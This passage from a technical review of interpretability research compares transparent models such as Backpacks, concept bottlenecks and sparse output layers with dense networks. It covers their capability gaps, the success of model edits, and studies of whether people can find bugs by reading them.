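Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of the j-th word, and αₗⱼ is a non-negative weight that an ordinary transformer computes from the whole text. The total o determines the probability of each next word. A person can interpret a sense vector by checking which next words it makes more likely. One vector for "science" raises the probability of "fiction" and "denial", and another that of "replication" and "citation". Changing a vector shifts predictions in the same direction wherever the word appears, by an amount that varies.

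This Backpack had 170 million weights, with 124 million in the transformer that computes α and 46 million in the sense vectors. It reached about the same loss as a plain transformer with 124 million weights, with perplexities (the exponential of the loss) of 20.1 and 20.2 respectively. The transparent model needed 37% more weights and took longer to converge.

The Backpack and the transformer had nearly identical losses but different abilities. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from distant context, the Backpack scored 37.5% and the transformer 34.9%. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the Backpack scored 76.3% and the transformer 81.9%. The Backpack made almost a third more grammatical errors, so the pair would not have been matched for a study of grammar bugs.

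The two models also differed in the bias that Hewitt and colleagues tried to edit. They gave each model prompts about people in stereotypically male or female jobs, such as "My CEO said that", and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. An unbiased model would score 1. Before editing, the transformer scored 7.02 and the Backpack 4.34, and the researchers had no strong hypothesis about why. While inspecting the Backpack, they had noticed that sense vector 10 of many job words carried the stereotype. Setting that vector to zero for the job words lowered the Backpack's score to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each job lowered it to 2.16. On the transformer, removing an estimated gender direction from each job word's input vector lowered the score only to 6.72.

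The transformer had more bias to remove, so the Backpack's larger improvement can't be explained by its having more room to improve. Measured by the distance from 1, the best Backpack edit removed 65% of the bias and the transformer edit removed 5%. This experiment also comes closer to testing readability than the circuit measurements do, because people found the responsible part by looking at it and then changed it. Its weak point is the dense model's edit, which Hewitt and colleagues chose as the nearest equivalent of their own method. That edit changes only a word's input vector, and the layers above can rebuild the association from the rest of the sentence. A stronger method might have done much better. They also tried replacing a fact, making the Backpack associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple, but illustrated this only with sample texts.

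In a 2024 follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues used stronger editing methods. They gave a model one simple example of each desired behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and tested it on longer, more natural passages. To limit side effects, they allowed the model's loss on general text to rise only by a tiny fraction. This makes methods easier to compare, because almost any fix looks good if it is allowed to damage the model's other behaviour.

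The comparison covered three ways of applying the examples to the same 170-million-weight Backpack: retraining all the weights, LoRA (a common method that makes a small, restricted change to a network's matrices), and retraining only about ten sense vectors per example. The table gives the average gain in success rate across six tasks, in percentage points.

| Allowed rise in loss | All weights | LoRA | Sense vectors |
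|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

All three methods start from the same model, so there is no capability gap or difference in headroom. The sense vectors did best, and their proportional lead was largest under the strictest limit. However, a program chose which sense vectors to retrain, so the experiment shows the value of parts with separate, additive effects but does not test whether people benefit from reading them. Editing sense vectors also had more effect than the other methods on related questions whose answers should have stayed the same, except under the strictest limit.

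Hewitt and colleagues then used the small Backpack to correct GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion weights. They added the change that editing had made to the Backpack's predictions to GPT-J's own predictions:

log p_new = log p_GPT-J + β (log p_edited − log p_original) + constant

The last two probabilities come from the Backpack after and before editing, and β is a strength close to 1. The best method depended on how much side damage was allowed. Under the strictest limit, the Backpack's correction raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points on average, while LoRA on GPT-J itself raised it by 1.0 and retraining all its weights gave no gain. At a limit of 0.01%, LoRA gained 6.1 points and the correction 5.6. At 0.1%, both methods of retraining GPT-J gained more than the correction, 11.5 and 10.8 points compared with 8.3.

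Hewitt and colleagues concluded that weaker models may be stronger editing targets because of their architecture. Their experiment handles the capability gap well, since every method has to improve the same dense model from the same starting point. It is harder to credit the architecture, because the Backpack also differs from GPT-J in size, and a small dense transformer might supply useful corrections in the same way. They also tried 25 random settings for each method on the Backpack but only 10 for each method of retraining GPT-J, after finding that a large search was crucial for every method.

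Later attempts to convert an existing model into a Backpack have gone badly. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) describes trying this with further training on SmolLM2-360M, a dense model with 360 million weights. The training produced sense vectors but sharply reduced the model's ability to predict text, even under favourable conditions. The suggested cause is that everything relevant to a prediction has to pass through a mixture of a few vectors. Hewitt and colleagues had not been able to train a model with more than 170 million weights, so it remains unclear how much larger a Backpack would have to be to match a stronger dense model.

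### Equal compute, with and without concepts

Guide Labs has run the most systematic comparison at equal compute, though it sells transparent models and was evaluating its own product. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it trained two kinds of language model with and without a concept module. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, a diffusion model, fills in masked tokens. The module sits between the backbone and the output layer and rewrites the backbone's internal state as a sum of named concepts, concepts the model discovers itself, and a residual.

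For each kind of model, the company fixed four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of network at each. It then estimated the lowest loss that each budget could buy and fitted a power law:

L = a · C^α

L is the loss, C the compute and a a constant. The exponent α was −0.060 for the ordinary next-token models and −0.070 for those with concepts. For the diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Guide Labs describes the difference as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale.

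The wording can mislead because the offset is in the exponent, so the ratio between the two losses keeps changing as compute grows. It shifts in the concept models' favour by about 2% for every tenfold increase in compute for the next-token models and 4% for the diffusion models. Guide Labs doesn't expect this to continue. It uses the same number of concepts in every model, so the module accounts for about 89% of a network with 10 million weights but about 4% of one with 8 billion. The smallest concept models therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

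The exponents also allow a rough conversion between loss and compute. With an exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 10% higher than a dense model's at equal compute performs like a dense model trained with about a fifth of the compute. If the same exponent applied to Gao and colleagues' Python models, which is only a guess, a dense model trained with as much compute as the weight-sparse model would have a loss 24% to 34% lower. Models matched on loss can therefore differ greatly in the compute used to train them.

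Models with and without concepts can be compared directly over only about a factor of ten in compute, although Guide Labs describes the study as covering more than three orders of magnitude. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. The wider range includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations but has no dense counterpart. The loss predicted for it from the small concept models was 2.61, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This shows that concept models scale predictably, but the loss of a dense 8-billion-weight model trained in the same way is still unknown.

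The loss in capability also depends on how strict the constraint is. Guide Labs trained a smaller model without the residual, so that everything had to pass through concepts, and capability fell enough that Guide Labs kept the residual. The release announcement for *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the concept module makes over 84% of the contribution to each token. That figure includes about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 that the model discovered without human labels. An analyst can't simply look up what a discovered concept means, so people can directly read less of the model than the 84% suggests.

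### Steerling-8B and its peers

Guide Labs claims, based on a comparison with six models, that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar-sized models trained on more compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, and the six others averaged about 58%. The claim is true of their average, but the best of them, OLMo 2, scored almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B.

The average depends heavily on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column below leaves it out.

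| Model | Seven benchmarks | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B has a higher average score than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek when mathematics problems are included, but a lower one than both when they are excluded. It scored only 14.0% on those problems after its main training run. Guide Labs then trained it further on a mixture with more mathematics and code, which raised the score to 44.4%. This kind of further training is normal practice, but it means that two models with similar averages can have very different skills. A researcher who paired Steerling-8B with LLaMA 2 as equally capable would find many more arithmetic failures in LLaMA 2 and more failures of common-sense reasoning in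 Steerling-8B.

The editing tests have no dense baseline. Guide Labs steered Steerling-8B's text towards a chosen concept by adding that concept's vector to the model's internal states. It compared the steered text with the model's unsteered text and with text written after the concept's name and description had been added to the prompt. A language model judged the results for 72 random concepts, giving each text a score from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and another for quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for concept and 0.97 for quality. Prompting scored 0.91 and 1.59, and its combined score was higher, at 1.16 compared with 1.02 for steering.

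The concept module had not made the model reliably editable. Steering lowered the quality of the text, and roughly a third of concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs concluded that the model had no way to respond to injected concepts because its training had never included them. It therefore added short phases of training with injected concepts, along with the extra mathematics and code, and the combined steering score rose to 1.15. In a separate, shorter experiment, the steering phases improved both steering scores and left general benchmark results almost unchanged.

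Some of the improvement therefore came from training for steering rather than from the named concepts. Researchers can also extract steering vectors from ordinary networks, and a dense model might respond better to them after similar training. Guide Labs already has dense models from its compute study, trained on the same data with the same backbones as the concept models. Steering both kinds with equal effort would show how much the named concepts add.

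## Experiments that keep one backbone and change only the readable part

Two separately trained models learn different features, even when nobody intends them to. Researchers can avoid much of this difference by training one network and giving it two output parts, one dense and one readable. Both versions then compute the same features from the same photograph, so a feature that responds to water when it should respond to snorkels does so in both. Any difference in how easily people find the fault comes from the output part.

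### A sparse output layer on a frozen network

Wong and colleagues did this in 2021 with networks that were standard at the time, ResNet-50 for photographs and BERT for text. They froze the trained network, recorded its features for the training examples, and rescaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then fitted a new output layer by minimising an error term plus the penalty described earlier, a combination called the elastic net:

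(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λR(β)

X contains the features, one row per example for N examples, and y contains the correct answers. The layer consists of the coefficients β and a constant β₀, and R(β) is the mix of squared and absolute coefficients given earlier. For classification, an error term suited to probabilities replaces the squared error, and the penalty stays the same.

The method starts with a λ so high that every coefficient is zero, then lowers it in a hundred steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This produces a series of layers, from an empty one to a nearly dense one. Wong and colleagues held back a tenth of the training data and used it to choose one layer by the 5% rule described earlier. They call this threshold illustrative. A stricter threshold would narrow the accuracy gap but lengthen the list of features a person has to read.

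| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 72.24% | 7% |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07% | 73.48% | 16% |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 83.30% | 77.40% | 35% |
| Toxic comments, Toxic-BERT | 83.33% | 82.47% | 5% |
| Toxic comments, Debiased-BERT | 91.61% | 87.59% | 48% |

These gaps are far smaller than the 23 points between a black box and a sequential concept bottleneck on birds, but they remain. The gap for Debiased-BERT is only 4 points, yet the sparse version makes almost 50% more errors than the dense one. A study that counted how many errors people corrected would still favor the sparse version, because it has more errors to correct.

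### What people could do with the sparse layer

In one test, people saw five of the features that a layer used to recognise a class, each as a synthetic picture that activates the feature strongly, along with their coefficients. They didn't know the class. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Over 1,000 tasks per layer, people chose it 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

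The score depended on the model's choice, not the true label, so neither layer could gain by being more or less accurate. The sparse layer also scored higher when the correct photograph showed something other than the target class, at 57% against 31% for the dense layer.

Wong and colleagues had trained the ResNet-50 in this test on images altered to fool it, which tends to produce features that are easier to picture but lowers accuracy. It scored 61.2% with its dense layer and 57.7% with its sparse one. The five features also covered a much larger share of the sparse layer, which used about 39 per class. The dense layer uses all 2,048, although the researchers drew only from those with coefficients above 5% of the largest. The test therefore measures how much a person can learn from five features, and an analyst with an hour could look at more.

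How well a few features represent a dense layer depends on the network. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest coefficients per class, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 58.5% on ImageNet with its dense layer and 69.8% with its sparse one. The wider network scored 72.4% and 73.5%, so ten features represented its dense layer nearly as well as its sparse one. On toxic comments, with only the five largest coefficients kept, the dense layer scored 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the sparse layer scored 82.3%.

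Another test was more like debugging. For each layer, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of classes that relied on the same feature, such as marimbas and ice lollies. People saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most. They said whether the six photographs shared a pattern and, if so, described it and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. People recognised a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer.

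However, people judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be part of the surroundings, the kind of pattern a debugger looks for. If the 20% is a ratio and that share was lower by more than a sixth, people found fewer misleading cues in the sparse layer than in the dense one. The sparse layer may rely on fewer such cues, which would be good for its users but would leave debuggers fewer of them to find.

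A third test used film reviews. For each feature, a program listed the words that raised it and the words that lowered it. It then took a review that the model had labelled positive, found a word that raised one of the features in use, and replaced it with a word that lowered the same feature. For example, "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis". These swaps flipped the label 73.1% of the time for the sparse layer and 52.2% for the dense layer. The program followed the same procedure for both layers and tested only reviews in which it could make a swap for each.

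Some of that 21-point difference may be unrelated to readability. The elastic-net penalty shrinks coefficients, and a layer with smaller coefficients usually gives scores closer to 0.5, so a smaller change flips its answer. In the examples that Wong and colleagues print, the sparse layer's score falls from 0.73 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Replacing random words in the same reviews would show how easily each layer's answer changes in general.

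The fourth test has no dense comparison. In the sparse version of the specially trained network, setting one feature per image to zero corrected 5,673 errors on the ImageNet test images, about a quarter of the total. Wong and colleagues sampled 1,330 of these images and asked people whether the responsible feature matched the image. People said yes for 70.7%, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature.

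People can therefore often recognise the pattern that misled the sparse model. The result doesn't show that they would do worse with the dense layer, because the test's control was a random feature. The photographs were also a favourable sample, since a single feature explained each error. Finding that feature required knowing the right label, which an analyst has for a test set but not for new photographs.

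### Bugs that appear in both versions

Toxic-BERT, a model that flags abusive comments, was known to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of abuse. To measure this bias, its makers originally needed comments labelled by the group they mentioned. Wong and colleagues could see the bias in the sparse layer, where such words made up 27% of the words in the word clouds for the features that detect toxicity. The share was 7.5% for the dense layer's ten most heavily weighted features.

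Debiased-BERT was a later version trained to remove the bias. Its sparse layer no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but the same words filled 43% of the word clouds for the features that detect harmless comments. This suggested that the training had overcorrected. The researchers tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version had labelled correctly. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, and the original dense version classified 62.2% as non-toxic.

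The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the sparse version had labelled all of the sentences as toxic before the change, while the original may already have called some of them harmless. If the sentences came from the test set, half of which is toxic, the original's 8.4% error rate means that it missed at most 17% of the toxic comments. Even in that worst case, the added word must have flipped the original's answer on roughly 40% of the sentences. The changes in score may have been small, since the sparse version's toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 in the three printed examples.

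Photographs gave similar but weaker evidence. People had noticed that the sparse ImageNet layer associated chain-link fences with ball players and water with snorkels. When Wong and colleagues pasted fences or water into other photographs, the sparse version changed its answer as expected, and the dense version sometimes did too.

Debiased-BERT is 4 points more accurate with its dense layer, and debugging doesn't require giving up that accuracy, because an analyst can read the sparse version, form a suspicion and check it on the dense one. The sparse version's lower accuracy then matters less than whether the two versions behave alike. Wong and colleagues did not time anyone looking for the same bug without the sparse layer. Once someone suspects identity words, they can easily test this by adding one to a sentence, without access to the model's internals.

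### Concept bottlenecks built after training

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned frozen networks into concept bottlenecks. For each concept, such as stripes, they took 50 pairs of images with and without it and trained a linear classifier to separate them by their features. The direction c that best separates the two groups represents the concept. For a new image x with features f(x), the concept's value is

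value = ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

where the top of the fraction multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from these values. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid, with a residual path that runs from all the original features to the answer and learns to correct the concept layer's mistakes.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | With residual path |
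|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Birds (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-100, the concepts-only version trails the original by 18 points, so sharing a backbone doesn't guarantee a small gap. The researchers attribute the gap to their list of 170 concepts being too coarse to separate 100 similar classes. The residual path closes most of the gap but isn't human-readable.

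Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits on ten planted bugs. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs did not. The edit set the coefficient of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining coefficients to compensate. Averaged over the ten cases, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the concepts-only version and from 65.7% to 71.3% for the hybrid. Both versions started at nearly the same accuracy, so room for improvement can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the hybrid's residual path still carried information about the dog. The averages have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the 3.8-point difference between the gains is only suggestive.

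A second experiment with people found almost no such difference. Thirty machine-learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest coefficients for a class and chose which to remove, without knowing what the planted bug was or seeing any accuracy figures. They took about 34 seconds per case. Removing the concepts they chose raised accuracy by 9.9 points for the concepts-only version and 9.4 for the hybrid. The concepts in this experiment came from text descriptions instead of labelled images, which may have changed how much of each bug the readable part captured.

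The study's best feature is its control, in which removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the concepts-only version and 2.0 in the hybrid. The random removals and those chosen by people started from the same model, so there was no capability gap, and the difference of about 11 points between them shows that people used the concept names to make good choices. This is some of the clearest evidence that readable parts help people repair a model.

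Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a dense network is harder to repair. They write that even the hybrid's smaller improvements "would not be possible with the vanilla model", but their main editing results include no attempt to edit the original network. Someone could subtract the direction of the same "dog" concept vector from that network's features. *HIVE* and the unmatched editing studies also lacked an equally good tool for the dense model, and using one backbone doesn't solve that problem.

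*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) provides part of the missing comparison for corrections to single predictions. Adding a residual path to post-hoc bottlenecks slightly improved predictions but had no significant effect on how much concept corrections helped. Fine-tuning the black box to use concept corrections consistently worked better than either kind of post-hoc bottleneck. The researchers chose datasets on which the simple post-hoc version responded badly to corrections, which favoured their fine-tuning method, but the results show that a dense network can gain some of the benefit of a bottleneck through further training.

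Ghosh and colleagues also kept the image features fixed when they built the rule-based models described earlier. A selector sends each photograph either to a set of rules or to a residual network. The researchers repeated the process on the residual until the rules covered at least 90% of the photographs or the residual's accuracy fell below 70%. The photographs left at the end are the harder ones, so an analyst who reads only the rules will miss many of the inputs on which the model is most likely to fail.

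### Bridges between a sparse and a dense transformer

To make the steps before the output layer readable too, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse transformer to follow the computations of an existing dense one. They placed a bridge between the two networks before every attention step and every MLP step (the part of each layer that processes one position at a time). One half of each bridge converts the dense network's internal values into the sparse network's, and the other half converts them back.

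The researchers trained the sparse network to predict text and the bridges to convert values accurately. They also trained on hybrid runs, which start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Each hybrid run had to give nearly the same predictions as the dense network alone. With L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the two networks, so they trained only on runs that cross over once.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks in a four-layer dense transformer. In the first, a channel in the sparse network recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the sparse network a string that opened with a double quote and changed the channel to the value it would have had for a single quote. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense network's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

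The second task was to predict what follows `True` in a line of Python, which should be a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. A channel in the sparse network was strongly negative on lines that begin with words such as `if` and `while`. On a line ending in `return True`, the researchers moved the channel towards its `while True` value. The dense network became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotation marks, perhaps because the change altered only part of what the dense network used to choose.

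The bracket-counting attack described earlier also worked on dense models, but only because they happened to share the weight-sparse model's weakness. Bridges give a reason to expect a finding in one network to carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and neither experiment involved a bug. Both changed correct behaviour by changing internal values for a particular prompt, without changing the weights. The sparse network has its own weights, so the two networks share a backbone only as far as training has made their computations agree.

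### Rewriting a trained network's weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the second network. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a person can inspect or remove units one at a time. The method looks for the A and B that minimise

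average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

Here h is a list of numbers that enters the matrix when the network runs on sample text, ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries, and K is the total number allowed.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and later one matrix in newer models with up to 27 billion weights. They compared circuits only between replacements whose losses were within 0.001 of each other. At these closely matched losses, their circuits needed far fewer connections than those from two rival methods to keep the model's performance on four small language tasks. To separate the benefit of sparsity from that of splitting the matrix, they also rewrote the original matrix as the exact product of two dense matrices. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no capability gap, but the resulting circuits needed more connections than the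 sparse ones.

Small errors add up when the method replaces the whole network. Rewriting all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse network trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The rewritten network needed under 1% as much text.

However, that further training weakens the link to the original GPT-2. It trained the network to predict the next word in real text, not to match the original's predictions, so it may have removed some of the original's bugs and introduced others. For someone debugging the original, how often the two networks agree matters more than a low loss.

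For the prompt "The opposite of up is", the researchers used the inputs that one readable sparse unit reads to make a small edit to a layer 8 matrix in the original dense network. The strongest version raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, which increases the odds of "down" over "left" by about 24%. For a similar gain, the edit disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than LoRA or an edit based on a random unit. An edit built from the dense network's activation on that prompt did better still. The comparison is fair because all of these edits changed the same network, but it covers only one prompt, and the best result did not need the readable unit.

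### Where a readable stand-in differs from its original

Each of these methods produces a simpler stand-in for a dense network, which is tested mostly on ordinary data. When Yan and colleagues removed three-quarters of the nonzero entries, the version fitted to sample text was further from the original weights (relative error 0.415) than a version fitted to the weights alone (0.366), but it raised the loss on ordinary text by less. Its remaining connections mainly served inputs that occur often, so it handled other inputs less well.

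Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep, to predict which bracket closes each open one. They then simplified the second attention layer, in one version by reducing the vectors that determine where it attends to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On patterns missing from the training data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

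When the researchers instead made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, it matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. An analyst who studied this version would overestimate how well the original handles deep brackets and could miss a bug, while one who studied the four-dimensional version would report bugs that the original doesn't have.

Friedman and colleagues also found the problem in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that helps copy names from earlier in the code, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear drop in agreement, perhaps because real code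 contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

One explanation is that simplification keeps the features that vary most and discards weak ones that matter only in rare cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's internal values vary most, the easy feature could still be read perfectly, but the hard one could be read only at chance accuracy until they kept at least four directions.

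A sparse output layer could fail in the same way. It keeps only the 20 or so of 2,048 features that are most useful for a class on ordinary photographs, and a feature it drops might matter only for a rare kind of image. Comparing accuracy won't detect this, because two layers that score 72% and 74% may still disagree on many photographs. The "christianity" test suggests that the difference may be larger on unusual inputs. The two versions of Debiased-BERT were 4 points apart in accuracy on the test set and 12 points apart in the share of altered sentences they classified as harmless, though the choice of sentences accounts for some of the 12-point gap.

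Distillation is a riskier way to build a stand-in, because it trains a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Researchers have used it to turn black boxes into more readable models, for instance in medicine. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often the student gives the same answer as the teacher. When the teacher was a small network trained on a few handwritten digits, the two agreed on over 99% of test images. When it was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100, they agreed on only about 77%, even though the student had the same architecture and could in principle have matched the teacher exactly.

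The students failed to match the teacher even on the images used for copying, which Stanton and colleagues attributed to the training procedure. When they started a student from a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement on those images. This favours methods that keep the original's weights or features over methods that train a new network to imitate it. Wong, Yuksekgonul and Yan and their colleagues all keep the original's weights or features. Gao and colleagues' bridges fall in between, because the sparse network starts from scratch but must match the dense network at every step.

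Later work has not overturned the result. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, for language models, this agreement was only weakly related to student performance, so a student's good score is poor evidence that it copies its teacher's behaviour.

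Agreement also needs a baseline, because two accurate models often agree even if neither is a copy of the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with another that had learned from a different teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher almost as well as the first student did. A researcher could check a sparse output layer in the same way, by testing whether it agrees with its dense original more than with a second dense network trained from another seed.

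An analyst can catch a false alarm by running the suspect input through the original model, as Wong and colleagues did with their altered sentences. A bug that the readable version lacks is harder to catch, because inspecting that version gives an analyst no reason to look for it.

### Bugs that a transparent backbone might not have

Measuring the natural direct effect requires a transparent model that has kept the dense model's bugs. Putting a readable output layer on the dense model's features comes close to producing such a model. Because it reuses those features, this experiment can't show whether a network trained to be transparent from the start would have had different bugs.

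An experiment with one backbone leaves out any effect that training for transparency has on the features a network learns, and that effect could be large. In Koh and colleagues' experiment with changed backgrounds, the bottlenecks made far fewer errors than the standard network, probably because they learned less of the planted bug when trained with concept labels. A bottleneck built afterwards on the standard network's frozen features would start from features that already contain the background, and its concept values might depend on it too. An experiment with one backbone would also leave out any harm from transparency, such as new bugs that appear when a constrained network lacks a feature it needs.

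The design also tests readability only in the part that changed. If a ResNet-50 computes a feature that responds to both feathers and grass, a sparse output layer can show that the class "quill" depends on that feature, but not why the earlier layers combine the two. Reading the changed part may therefore reveal a bug without providing a way to fix it. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' rules exposed their network's reliance on backgrounds, but the researchers still had to retrain the network to remove that reliance.

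## Experiments that hold the predictions or the bug fixed

A network and its sparse output layer share features but disagree on some inputs, so people who debug them start from slightly different lists of failures. Researchers can remove this difference too, by showing everyone the same predictions and varying only whether people see how the model computes them. They can also give everyone the same bug to find, by planting a known one and counting how often investigators discover it.

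### Identical prices, with the coefficients shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a coefficient and adds up the results. One version used two facts:

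price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One version of the model predicted apartment prices from the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers gave bathrooms and floor area the same coefficients in both versions, and chose ordinary apartments for which both versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the price. Differences in model capability could not affect the comparison, because every group saw the same mistakes, with the same mix of bugs and the same headroom.

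The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, they estimated the prices of twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate |
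|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's price, and people who saw all eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. But understanding the two-feature model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. In the preregistered comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, the difference was only $4,000 (p = 0.5). Following the model would have helped, since its prices were more accurate than participants' own estimates.

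Comparing everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who didn't gives a less stable result. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients strayed about $12,000 further from the model's price than people who didn't. In the third, they stayed about $12,000 closer. The two differences are statistically significant but opposite, so the experiments show no consistent effect.

### When the model is badly wrong

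The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, a fault that anyone can see by reading it. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000, but would have priced it at $816,000 with one bathroom. Participants saw a price of $1.5 million whichever version they had.

People who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct this price. The table shows how much closer their answers stayed to it than the answers of people who saw only the price. The effects are in standard deviations of the answers, converted from the published test statistics as 2t/√N.

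| Experiment | People compared | What changed | Effect of seeing coefficients | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 802 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4, no message | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's price | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 4, with message | 403 | A message flagged unusual apartments | 0.00 | 0.996 |

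These are small to moderate effects. In the first experiment, 0.19 standard deviations came to about $37,000. In the fourth, people who saw the coefficients but no message valued the apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who saw only the price. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The result was similar for an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The gap between the groups was $110,000 without the message and $50,000 with it, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant.

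The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The groups with a model stayed about equally close to its price, but people who saw coefficients made larger errors relative to the sale price. People without a model made smaller errors than those who had one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. People who saw coefficients may have had too much on the screen to notice that the apartment was strange. They were also better at guessing the model's price, and writing down a high guess first may have raised their own estimates. The harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guess, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The message removed the harm, and so did asking people to value every apartment before they saw the model, which fits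 the idea that people were overlooking the apartment's oddities.

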